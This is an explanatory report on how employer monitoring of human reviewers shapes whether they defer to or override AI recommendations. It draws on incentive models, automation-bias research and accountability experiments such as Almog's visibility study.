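# How employer surveillance shapes whether human overseers defer to AI

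## Overseers who are themselves watched: the terms and the question

Many organisations let software recommend a decision and have a person accept, change or reject it. Radiologists review the regions that software flags on a scan, and hiring managers review the scores it gives job applicants. People call this arrangement human oversight, or keeping a "human in the loop", and it works only if the person objects when the software is wrong. Many of these people also have an employer who records and scores what they do and can discipline them for it.

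In a hypothetical case, a reviewer at an insurance company opens her forty-first claim of the morning, and the system recommends refusing it. She suspects a mistake because the claimant's letter mentions a second operation that is missing from the system's summary. To check, she would have to pull the hospital file, which takes 15 minutes. She also knows that her supervisor has a dashboard showing the share of recommendations each reviewer rejects. Her share was the highest on the team last month, and he asked her about it.

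Does the dashboard change what she does, and in which direction? The dashboard may push her to approve the refusal. One that counted her wrong decisions might lead her to fetch the file instead. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (Khan, 2026), a survey of US bills on human review, lists the pressure on workers to accept a recommendation among the unresolved questions.

### Who counts as an overseer, and what an overseer can do

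In this report, an overseer is a person whose job includes accepting, changing or rejecting what an AI system or algorithm recommends. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, under which oversight exists only when an organisation assigns people to it, trains them and gives them a place in its structure. It separates a task layer, where people do the work with the AI's help, from an oversight layer, where someone monitors that work and steps in. In its hospital example, the radiologist who reads a head scan with the software's flags beside it is in the task layer, and the senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is in the oversight layer. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) also distinguishes a system's user from the people who oversee it.

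Both radiologists are overseers in the wide sense, since both can reject the software's finding and an employer can count how often they do. The line between their roles is blurry. Gaube and colleagues, for example, describe a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report for one patient as oversight in real time. The distinction still matters because the front-line reader has patients waiting and checks the software as part of other work, while the auditor's job is to check it.

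*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work. Roughly, the overseer must be able to change the outcome (causal power), know enough to judge it (epistemic access), control her own conduct (self-control) and mean to prevent harm (fitting intentions). The claims reviewer can change the outcome, and could learn enough to judge it in fifteen minutes. The dashboard affects her intentions, because it gives her a reason to want a low number whatever she thinks of the claim.

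Deference means following the system's recommendation, whether or not it is right. An override is a decision by the overseer that departs from the recommendation, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that an overseer or a team rejects. Neither "deference" nor "override" implies praise or blame. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation, and treats the ability to tell good advice from bad separately.

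Rubber-stamping does carry blame. It means approving recommendations without checking them, or against one's own judgement. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives an example from recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*. A manager is trained to review every candidate's score, but in practice reads the candidates the tool has marked green, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections rubber-stamped and treats them as decisions made by the machine alone, even though a person entered them. The same manager can therefore be a real check on some applications and not on others.

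Resistance and gaming are both easy to confuse with an override. Resistance means ignoring, contesting or openly refusing a system or the monitoring that comes with it. Gaming means changing inputs, records or behaviour so that a measure looks right while the work does not change as intended. Suppose the claims reviewer re-enters the claim with different codes until the system recommends payment, and then agrees with it. The claimant gets the money and the override rate stays low, but the employer never learns that the system made a mistake. Overriding the system and writing down the reason is part of the reviewer's job, not resistance or gaming.

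### The four results of a reviewed recommendation

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the overseer follows it or rejects it. That makes four possible results. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted all of them in an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI system advised them, and the experimenters chose the cars so that its advice was right exactly three times in four. These are the shares of all decisions, averaged over the versions of the display that participants saw:

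| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer follows it | 54.2% (a right decision stands) | 15.3% (the system's error gets through) |
| Overseer rejects it | 20.8% (the overseer adds an error) | 9.7% (the overseer catches an error) |

The whole upper row of the table is deference. Everyone wants overseers to defer when the recommendation is correct, so deference is a fault only on the right-hand side, where the recommendation is wrong. The other fault in the table is deferring too little, by rejecting a correct recommendation.

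These participants were right in about 64% of their decisions, whereas accepting everything unread would have scored 75%. This counts against treating overrides as a sign of diligence. However, the participants were members of the public on a fixed fee (the experimenters excluded professional car dealers), and experts with something at stake might do better. Accepting everything would also have let through all the system's errors, which an overseer is there to catch.

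An override rate adds together the two cells in the lower row, so it doesn't distinguish rejecting a wrong recommendation from rejecting a right one. For example, if a system is right on 90 of 100 claims, two reviewers who each reject ten recommendations will both show a 10% override rate on their supervisor's dashboard. But if one rejects the ten wrong recommendations, that reviewer ends with 100 right decisions, while a colleague who rejects ten right ones and accepts all the wrong ones ends with 80.

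Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make the same complaint about research. They reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which does not show whether the agreement was appropriate. They distinguish over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting right advice). They also note that agreement does not necessarily mean influence. If the reviewer would have refused the claim anyway, her agreement with a recommendation to refuse it does not show that the system influenced her. To address this, 20 of the 22 experiments asked people for a decision before they saw the advice and again afterwards. A workplace log that begins when the recommendation appears on the screen does not include that first decision.

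### Leaning on the machine, and distrusting it

People over-rely on machines even when no supervisor is monitoring them. Automation bias refers to the errors people make when they rely on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes the automated cue as a shortcut that people use instead of looking vigilantly. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, defines two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's directive without verifying it, or despite other information that contradicts it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Participants missed hazards when the software gave no alert, and they acted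 on false alerts.

The effect can be large, and expertise is only a partial defence. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after being shown a category supposedly suggested by AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experimenters had made up the suggestions, so the figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice and provide little evidence about any real product. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, had already concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

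The opposite tendency is undue distrust, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Many then chose the human, even after watching the algorithm do better. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), experts in a field are often more averse than others, and organisations tend to pick experts as overseers.

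Both tendencies complicate the question about surveillance. If reviewers in a closely monitored office accept 98% of recommendations, the monitoring may not be the reason. The system may be very good, or the reviewers may have stopped looking. Only comparing the same work under different monitoring can separate these explanations. The claims reviewer in the example does not have automation bias, because she has noticed the problem. If she approves the refusal anyway, her log entry will be the same as that of a colleague who noticed nothing. A better warning on the screen might help the colleague but would not help her.

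Employers can also bias overseers towards the machine or towards human judgement without monitoring them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two US missile-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. It traces a bias towards the machine in Patriot and towards the human in AEGIS to training, doctrine and procedure.

### What an employer can record

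Electronic monitoring is an employer's automatic recording of what workers do, where, and how fast. In vehicles it often uses telematics, which are devices that record and transmit a vehicle's location, speed and handling, often with cameras on the driver. A logging mandate is a law or company rule that requires a device to record an activity or workers to enter it into a system, as with the electronic logs in many trucks. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, track or rate work, or to discipline workers, either on its own or through a manager.

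For an overseer, the record can be of five quite different things:

- Agreement with the AI. The employer counts how often decisions match the recommendation, usually in the form of an override rate. An agreement target turns the count into a performance goal that rewards decisions close to the recommendation.
- Speed, as cases per hour or minutes per case. This number contains nothing about the AI, but accepting a recommendation takes a click and checking one can take a quarter of an hour.
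- Accuracy of outcomes. The employer finds out afterwards, from an audit or an appeal, whether the decision was right. This is the measure closest to what oversight is for and often the hardest to get. Nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.
- Amount of AI use, such as how many days a week someone opens the tool or how many requests they send it. A worker can score high here and reject most of what comes back.
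- The worker's body or movements: where she is, how fast she moves, whether her eyes are on the road or the screen.

The same record can serve different purposes. In *Human review*, its guidance on checking AI decisions, the ICO tells organisations to log each override with the reviewer's reasons, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough independence to challenge the system. Such a log can show where the AI keeps failing, but the insurance supervisor could also use it to build his dashboard.

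"Monitoring makes people defer" is therefore too vague to be true or false. The first thing to establish about any relevant experiment, workplace or law is which of the five the employer watched and what happened to people who scored badly.

### Managed by an algorithm, or appointed to check one

Much of what researchers know about workplace surveillance concerns people who are not overseers. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), an ethnography of an Amazon warehouse, describes a labour-tracking system that links productivity metrics to handheld and other devices and to the barcodes on products and badges. Workers showed several patterns of consenting to the system while also resisting it, and people had to resolve discrepancies between the labour it tracked and the labour workers actually did.

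Such findings do not transfer directly to the claims reviewer, because the algorithm tracks the warehouse worker, whose job does not include judging its output. When she works around the tracker, she departs from her job as the employer defines it, whereas a reviewer who rejects a bad recommendation is doing hers. A warehouse worker who gives in to a rate she thinks absurd bears most of the harm herself, but when the reviewer gives in, the harm falls on the claimant. The reviewer is probably also less sure of her judgment. The warehouse worker knows whether she has been working, while the reviewer only suspects that the system is wrong and so can more easily drop her objection.

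Overseers may treat a number that their pay or job depends on much as warehouse workers and truck drivers do, including by finding ways to satisfy it without doing what it was meant to encourage. Studies of those workers can suggest what to look for among overseers, but they cannot show how often overseers approve recommendations they believe to be wrong, because the workers mostly had no recommendations to approve. Some jobs combine the two positions, as when software fills a reviewer's queue and times her work while she checks another program's recommendations. Even there, a study of how she responds to the timing shows little about her checking unless someone also recorded which recommendations were right.

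## What incentive theory predicts a monitored overseer will do

Economists call a case like the claims reviewer's a principal-agent problem. An employer (the principal) wants a worker (the agent) to do something but sees only part of what the worker does. The usual method is to add up the downsides of each choice for the worker and find the choice with the smallest total. The small model below does this for an overseer. It is this report's own illustration, with made-up numbers, and is mainly useful for showing which way each downside pushes the overseer.

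### When an override is worth its cost

Suppose the software recommends refusing a claim, and the reviewer thinks the recommendation is wrong with probability p. If she follows a wrong recommendation, she expects blame, a penalty of A. If she rejects a right one, the penalty is O. Any override, right or wrong, also adds a burden of k, because she has to write down reasons, get approval or accept a worse score on the dashboard.

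On average, following costs her pA and overriding costs (1 − p)O + k. She overrides when following is the more expensive of the two, which works out as:

p > (O + k) / (A + O)

If we measure these burdens in hours, A = 10 means that the overseer would work ten unpaid hours to avoid the blame for one wrong refusal.

| Situation | A | O | k | She overrides if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, overrides are free | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
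| Equal blame, overrides are costly | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0.7 |
| Overrides are costly and the machine is her excuse | 2 | 10 | 4 | 1.17, so never |
| Following the AI itself looks bad, at a cost of 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.3 |

In the second row, she rubber-stamps a refusal that she thinks is 60% likely to be wrong. If her probabilities are accurate, most of the overrides she gives up when she puts the chance of a wrong refusal between 50% and 70% would have been correct. She still makes the overrides she is surest of, so her supervisor sees fewer overrides, with a larger share of them justified, and may conclude that the dashboard has improved her work.

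In the third row, the overseer approves the refusal even when she is certain it is wrong, because she loses 2 by following and 4 by overriding. The last row could describe an employer who worries about rubber-stamping and questions anyone who rarely disagrees. The penalty for following is subtracted from the numerator, giving (10 − 4)/20, so she rejects even recommendations that she thinks are 65% likely to be right.

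A threshold of 0.5 does not suit every job. If missing an error does more harm than adding one, as with a missed cancer, the patient is better off with an overseer who overrides on weaker suspicion. The consequences the overseer faces for each kind of mistake should be in proportion to the harm it does.

### Who gets the blame

A is large when the human operator is blamed for the machine's error. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this is common. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the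 safety driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that Uber's set-up had disabled the car's automatic braking.

An overseer who expects that treatment has a reason to override. But in another of Elish's cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, much of the blame fell on the operators for intervening. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the operators, thinking there was too much water, shut off pumps that the automatic system had started. The crumple zone can therefore raise O as well as A. If both double to 20 while k stays at 4, the threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.6, because k is now smaller relative to O and A. Any blame the overseer would get whatever she chose doesn't affect the threshold.

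People sometimes blame the machine for an accident. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and press coverage and lawsuits focused on the computer and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians had almost no way of knowing about the malfunction, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had established the fault.

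Elish studied press coverage and official reports on disasters, mostly in the United States. These sources show who was blamed afterwards, whereas A depends on what an overseer expects beforehand. A wrongly refused insurance claim rarely makes the news, and "the system recommended it" may be a good enough excuse inside the company. So A could easily be small for routine decisions.

Concern for reputation can shrink it further. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modelled managers who ignore what they know and copy other managers' investments because they worry about how the labour market will judge their ability. In the model, able managers tend to make the same mistakes, so a manager who is wrong along with others looks less incompetent than one who is wrong alone. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, sum up the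 fund manager's reasoning as "they can't fire all of us". A reviewer who makes the same mistake as software her company chose has a similar excuse.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on that paper, showed that managers can herd simply because they want to look right and so back the likelier answer, even if able people don't share mistakes. To adapt the argument to overseers, suppose the software is right 90% of the time, the reviewer's own reading is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the software is right about 69% of the time, so a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible drops her objection.

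That is sensible if both kinds of error do equal harm. But if a wrong refusal does four times the harm of a wrong payment, the company should pay whenever the chance that a refusal is wrong is above 20%, and here it is 31%. She follows the software anyway because her reputation depends on how often she is right, not on how much harm her errors do. Her employer also never learns that she disagreed.

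Unlike earlier research, *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that well-regarded people herd less, because they trust their own information more and can survive a bad outcome. It tests the prediction by comparing award-winning stock analysts with runners-up of similar ability. If the same holds for overseers, a senior reviewer should override the AI more readily than a new one with the same doubts.

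### Whether to check at all

So far the reviewer has had a suspicion to act on. On most claims she has none, and has to decide whether to look for a problem. Let q be the share of recommendations that are wrong and c the cost of a check that reveals the truth. If she approves everything unread, each claim costs her qA on average. If she checks, she pays c every time, plus k on the claims where she finds an error and overrides. Provided that she would otherwise approve, checking pays only if:

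q(A − k) > c

With q = 0.05, A = 10 and k = 4, she will spend up to 0.3 hours (18 minutes) on a check. The hospital file takes 15 minutes, so she fetches it. Without the dashboard, her limit would be 30 minutes. If k rose to 6, the limit would be 12 minutes and she would stop fetching files. A penalty on overrides therefore reduces checking as well, because finding an error is worth less to her if she is penalized for acting on it. When k is larger than A, she will not open the file even if it is already on her desk, since she would approve the refusal whatever it contained.

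The formula also implies that a better system gets less checking. If only one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, her 18-minute limit falls to under four minutes. It also implies that the incentive to skip the check is strongest on claims that look ordinary. On the forty-first claim, where the letter mentions a second operation, she might put the chance of error at 40%. Her limit is then 2.4 hours, so she fetches the file whether or not there is a dashboard, as long as she expects real blame for a wrong refusal.

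Speed targets act mainly through c, by making a reviewer give up more for every minute of checking. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of what happens when an employer can measure one part of a job but not another. In its main version, the worker can divide her attention freely between tasks, and how tired she gets depends only on the total. Under these assumptions, a reviewer whose bonus depends on claims cleared, and whose care in reading nobody can measure, finds clearing and checking equally tiring but earns a bonus only for clearing. Any bonus, however small, therefore moves all her attention to clearing.

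Without a bonus, a worker has no reason to prefer either task. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will willingly do some work for a fixed wage and divide it as the employer asks. They prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed wage is better than any bonus on the measured one, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Their running example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing, and a footnote describes a South Carolina teacher caught in 1989 giving her pupils the answers.

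The all-or-nothing result depends on the tasks competing for the same attention. When work on one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can help the unmeasured one. If reading files carefully also taught the reviewer to clear claims faster, a speed bonus would do less damage.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. For AI oversight, that favours a separate auditor without a quota over a front-line reader who is supposed to check the software between patients.

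### What a target does to the number

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern in the statistics tends to break down once somebody uses it as a means of control. People now call this Goodhart's law and apply it to almost any target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which it can happen. Suppose the insurance company notices that its most accurate reviewers have low override rates, because they seldom reject a correct recommendation, and makes a low rate the target. All four could then occur:

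- Regressional: a low rate is partly luck, so the reviewer with the lowest one may simply have had the easiest claims.
- Extremal: the pattern held among reviewers who rejected between 5% and 15% of recommendations. A reviewer who rejects none may not be reading them.
- Causal: the company's own intervention breaks the link. If it demands a second signature for every override, rates fall without anyone's judgement improving.
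- Adversarial: reviewers work on the number itself. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss the "cobra effect", after a story (possibly untrue) that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

The reviewer who re-codes a claim until the software's output matches her judgment is gaming in this adversarial sense. Gaming adds a third choice to the two in the model so far. Suppose the penalty for re-coding is 1, counting her time and the risk of discovery, and the penalty for an open override is 4. She will re-code whenever p is above 0.55. If the company then raises the override penalty from 4 to 40, her decisions do not change. The dashboard shows almost no overrides, claimants fare about as well as they did when overrides carried almost no penalty, and the company has lost its record of the software's mistakes.

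*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of how employers use algorithms to control workers, describes something close to this at a telecommunications company. Software recommended what the salespeople should do, but they could not see why. They often disagreed with it about which customers were worth pursuing, and because they were paid by commission, following a bad recommendation cost them money, so they complied only symbolically. The company eventually fired many of them, which suggests that they had underestimated the consequences of gaming the system.

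Kellogg and colleagues sort algorithmic control into six methods. Employers direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding. The claims reviewer faces several of these at once, because one program recommends a decision and another records whether she took it. Workers' responses, which Kellogg and colleagues call "algoactivism", range from individual workarounds to organising and legal action. A model of one person weighing what she stands to lose can explain the workarounds but not the organising.

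### Answering for the method or for the result

Psychologists approach the same problem through accountability, the expectation that one will have to justify oneself to somebody. Accountability can reduce bias, have no effect, or make bias worse, and Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large literature to ask when each happens. Much depends on what the person has to answer for. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) defines pure process accountability as judging how someone made a decision, with little regard for how it turned out, and pure outcome accountability as the reverse.

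Outcome accountability raises both A and O for an overseer. If the company audits a random sample of claims and doubles the penalty for both kinds of error, the reviewer's limit for a check rises from 18 minutes to 48, even with the dashboard running. The effect depends on which cases are reviewed. Auditing only overrides raises O alone and pushes her towards the software. When the software recommends refusal, appeals raise A alone and push her away from it, because claimants complain about losing money but not about receiving too much.

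Outcome accountability can also punish bad luck, and people find ways around it. Tetlock and Mellers recall that division managers at the food company Heinz, whose bonuses depended on earnings growing every year, shifted the timing of shipments to make earnings grow steadily. Tetlock and Mellers also imagine managers of intelligence analysts raising their accuracy scores by taking on more easy questions. An overseer who can choose her claims could also pick more easy ones.

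Process accountability avoids the problem of luck, and most laboratory studies favour it. In the model, a supervisor who asks the overseer how she reached a decision makes it less attractive for her to approve a claim unread. Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory advantage carries over to offices. Participants usually did not know which procedure their judges preferred, so they had to prepare a defence that would satisfy anyone. Employees generally know which procedure their supervisors prefer and may simply follow it. In *Do the Right Thing*, which simulated a meeting with real advertising staff, accountability could lead people to stress information that was acceptable to those they answered to but not always the most accurate.

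Process accountability could therefore have opposite effects on a reviewer, depending on the known good practice. If that practice is to read the file before looking at the recommendation, accountability should make her more careful. If it is to follow the tool unless there is a documented exception, accountability works like a higher k.

### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is professional ethics. A nurse or a judge may refuse to sign a decision she thinks is wrong, regardless of the effect on her score. Conscience can be treated as a part of A that the employer doesn't control. If a wrong refusal would trouble the reviewer as much as eight hours of unpaid work, A in the table's third row rises from 2 to 10, and she again overrides at 0.7. Whether conscience weighs that much for real overseers is an empirical question.

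The model also takes as given the reviewer's beliefs about how often the software is wrong. In practice she learns this by checking its output, so if she stops checking, she no longer finds out whether she should have continued. A reviewer with automation bias may never suspect an error.

This account also leaves out the influence of colleagues. The supervisor questioned the reviewer because her override rate was the highest on the team. If everyone responds by overriding less, someone still has the highest rate and faces the same pressure to override less. A team that openly backs its members' objections could instead make them more willing to override.

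### Predictions that evidence can test

The theories agree that what the employer measures matters, but they disagree about what should follow.

| What the employer measures | Prediction from the overseer's costs | Rival prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | Fewer overrides, less checking, more of the system's errors get through | Fewer recorded overrides but similar results, because overseers game the record |
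| Speed | Less checking, but overseers still reject the errors they notice | They also let known errors through, because writing up an override takes time |
| Accuracy | More checking, and overrides in better proportion to the harm | Herding: overseers move closer to the AI because it is the safer company to be wrong in |
| Amount of AI use | Overseers open the tool more often and reject as many recommendations as before | They read the count as a sign that management wants agreement, and defer more |
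| Body or movements | Less checking that takes the overseer away from the screen | Little change, if the overseer can do all her checking at the screen |

Professional ethics supplies a further rival for every row, which is that the monitoring changes nothing important.

An override rate alone is not enough to distinguish these predictions. Researchers also need the claimant's final outcome to separate deference from gaming, and the reviewer's private opinion to separate an error she missed from one she knowingly approved. Herding predicts that overseers scored on accuracy will agree with the AI more often both when it is right and when it is wrong, because agreeing protects them from blame. If they agree more often only when it is right, they are checking better.

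## Experiments on accountability, visibility and reliance on machine advice

Experimenters can put one group of people under observation, leave a similar group alone, and give both the same task and the same faulty machine. Employers rarely do this. Experimenters also know the right answers, so they can tell a good override from a bad one. But their participants are usually students or online workers who take part for an hour or so.

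### Answering for accuracy

In the oldest of these experiments, done for the NASA report, Skitka had 80 students fly eight short flights each in a simplified cockpit on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press the correct button whenever their plane passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges never were, so they could check the aid by glancing at them.

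On average, students with the aid followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others. They underestimated its accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. But students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges followed more wrong instructions and missed more unannounced events.

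If people make these errors because they have handed responsibility to the machine, one remedy is to give it back to them. Ordering them to check does not seem to be enough. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, some alone and some in pairs. Students told that they *could* verify the aid's instructions followed 3.84 of six wrong ones on average, and those told that they *must* followed 3.31, not a reliable difference. Adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction made no difference, and neither did a second crew member. Students who were taught about automation bias followed only 2.59 wrong instructions, but they missed as many unannounced events as the others.

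Skitka's later experiments suggest that the problem was that people didn't look at the gauges. When students read scenarios that gave both the computer's reading and the gauge's, along with the reliability of each, they showed no general preference for the computer. Anything that made people look at the gauges should therefore help.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again with a flight simulation. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. Accountability may have worked where the order to verify failed because participants expected someone to ask about the result.

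Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots similar opportunities for error in a more realistic simulator, but making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. In a post hoc analysis, the researchers found that pilots who *felt* accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. Pilots already answer to airlines and regulators, so a researcher's questions may have added little. Feeling accountable may also not have caused the extra checking, since conscientious pilots might do both.

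Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation. One was the 2000 cockpit study. In the other, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), 52 students searched simulated combat scenes with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students who had to account for their performance.

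Wilkins added an experiment in which 40 people played a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups shared different amounts and scored differently, even with no authority figure in the room. The interview group expected both to be recorded and to explain themselves, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two expectations.

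### Telling people they are responsible, and asking for reasons

Newer experiments with AI advice have mostly tested milder treatments than the cockpit study did. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to shortlist job applicants using a dashboard that gave AI recommendations. Some participants read beforehand that the system could make errors, and others read that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors increased checking, and people who checked more chose more suitable applicants. The reminder about responsibility did not increase checking, which surprised the researchers. Like Skitka's order to verify, the reminder described participants' duties but gave them no particular reason to expect questions later.

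Asking people for reasons has worked better. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports an experiment in which university students wrote a short research proposal and each received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with fictitious references. The main comparison covered 129 students. About half had to write a reason each time they accepted or rejected a suggestion, and the rest only had to decide.

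| | Decision only | Decision with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a sound suggestion | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted a flawed suggestion | 65% | 41% |

The difference for sound suggestions was not statistically significant. Overall, students who gave reasons decided correctly on about 73% of suggestions, compared with 58% for the others. Deference fell only where the machine was wrong, which is the pattern to hope for from an overseer. The reasons were often poor, though. Students who accepted flawed advice wrote things like "worth adding", and some pasted the same phrase into several boxes. The exercise was anonymous, so the benefit did not depend on a supervisor being able to trace a bad answer to its writer.

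Tao and colleagues asked for reasons both for following the advice and for overriding it. This matters for how an employer designs its forms, because if the claims reviewer has to write a paragraph only when she overrides the software, following it is quicker. Requiring a paragraph either way removes that difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an annotation experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work.

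### Being seen to rely on the AI

In all of these experiments, people answered for their decisions or explained them. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested what happens when an employer looks directly at how much someone relies on the machine. In July 2025 he hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. All had experience labelling data or doing similar work. The job took about half an hour and paid a flat $10.

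Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "keyboard". The worker chose a category and then saw the AI's recommendation. If it differed, the worker could keep the original answer or switch to the AI's, but could not pick a third category. Almog told workers, correctly, that the AI was right 85% of the time. A human resources specialist would then score everyone, and the company would invite 30% of them back at double the pay. Almog randomly assigned workers to three groups, and told them what the specialist would see:

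- Private: only the percentage of final answers that were correct.
- Public: the same percentage, plus how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.
- Public with reassurance: the same two numbers, with a note to workers that the specialist knew about their good track records.

Workers in every group also learned that the specialist would judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same kind of AI help. They therefore had no stated reason to hide their reliance on the AI. The two public groups behaved almost identically, so the table combines them.

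| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% (no significant difference) |
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Visibility reduced deference, and the work got worse. Most of the times that workers gave up switching to the AI's answer, the switch would have corrected a mistake. The AI was about 30 percentage points more accurate than the workers overall. This lead came entirely from the 47% of images on which they disagreed, since a worker and the AI were right or wrong together when they chose the same category. Where they disagreed, the AI was right about 60 percentage points more often than the worker.

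The public groups' extra overrides were no better than random ones, so they did not limit the loss of accuracy by rejecting only the AI's weaker recommendations. Almog took the private group's results and cancelled 14% of its switches at random, which brought its reliance down to the public groups' level. The accuracy it gained from the AI fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost the same as the public groups' gain of 20.3. The public groups also spent about two seconds longer on each first choice, without becoming more accurate.

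The loss of accuracy depends on the AI being much better than the workers at this task. If the AI had been right 40% of the time, the same reluctance to switch would probably have improved their work. The experiment therefore supports the claim that visibility can lower deference more strongly than the claim that lower deference is harmful.

Almog explains the behaviour with a confidence cutoff. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer whenever she is less confident in her own, so her cutoff is 85%. If she expects to lose marks for relying on the AI, she lowers her cutoff. This resembles the last case in the previous section's model, where following the AI looks bad in itself.

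Workers were right to expect a penalty for relying on the AI. Almog asked 93 returning workers from the public groups to score 20 profiles of their colleagues, each showing accuracy and reliance on the AI. The evaluators' pay depended partly on a matched colleague's accuracy in the next session, and giving a colleague a higher score made a match with them more likely. On average, evaluators added one point for each percentage point of accuracy and subtracted 0.36 for each percentage point of reliance, so three extra switches lowered a colleague's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Reliance had a statistically significant effect on the scores given by 70 of the 93 evaluators, and 69 of those 70 gave lower scores for more reliance.

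A worker who expected her evaluator to use that exchange rate would lower her cutoff from 85% to 49%, so she would keep an answer she thought had only an even chance of being right. The actual drop in switching was modest. Workers may have expected a milder penalty, or few images may have fallen between those two cutoffs.

The reassurance was meant to reduce the worry, on the theory that an evaluator who already thinks well of a worker will infer less from her use of the AI. It had no effect. In a questionnaire, workers often said the reassurance raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

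To find out what workers were afraid of revealing, Almog also let them choose one quality for the company to mention in public feedback: effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. In the private group 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% in the public groups, where workers learned that the feedback would also report whether they had used the AI more than average. The difference suggests workers feared looking unsure of themselves. However, Almog had also reminded the public groups that heavy reliance on the AI might concern future employers, and the reminder could have caused that fear.

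The main effect does not seem to require a financial incentive. Almog reports a companion experiment in which people relied less on the AI when others could see them relying on it, even though the observers' opinions did not affect pay.

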